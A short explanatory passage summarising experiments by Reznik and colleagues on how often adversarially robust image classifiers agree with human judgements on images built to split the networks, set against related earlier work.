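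Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is chance, on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same picture matched a person's choice between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better than chance even when all ten people agreed.

The design explains part of this result. Two networks that give opposite answers can't both match the same person, so the four networks had to average about 50%. But individual networks could have scored far from 50%. If one had classified images as people do, it would have scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. The result therefore shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the others, but it doesn't measure how far they all are from people.

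Pictures designed for other networks give a better measure of that distance. The four networks matched people on these pictures between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These networks matched an individual's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, networks with higher robust accuracy did not match people significantly more often.

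This is compatible with the earlier evidence of resemblance between robust networks and people. Gaziv and colleagues showed that robust networks can find changes that affect people, which requires only that networks and people share some sensitivities. Reznik and colleagues looked for images that networks and people judge differently. Many of those images lie far outside the training balls, where adversarial training doesn't directly determine the right class.

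Reznik and colleagues tested only robust networks, so their results don't show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to human judgement. They cite earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 which suggest that it does. In those experiments, researchers designed images that a robust and an ordinary network would classify differently, and people's judgements tended to match the robust network's.
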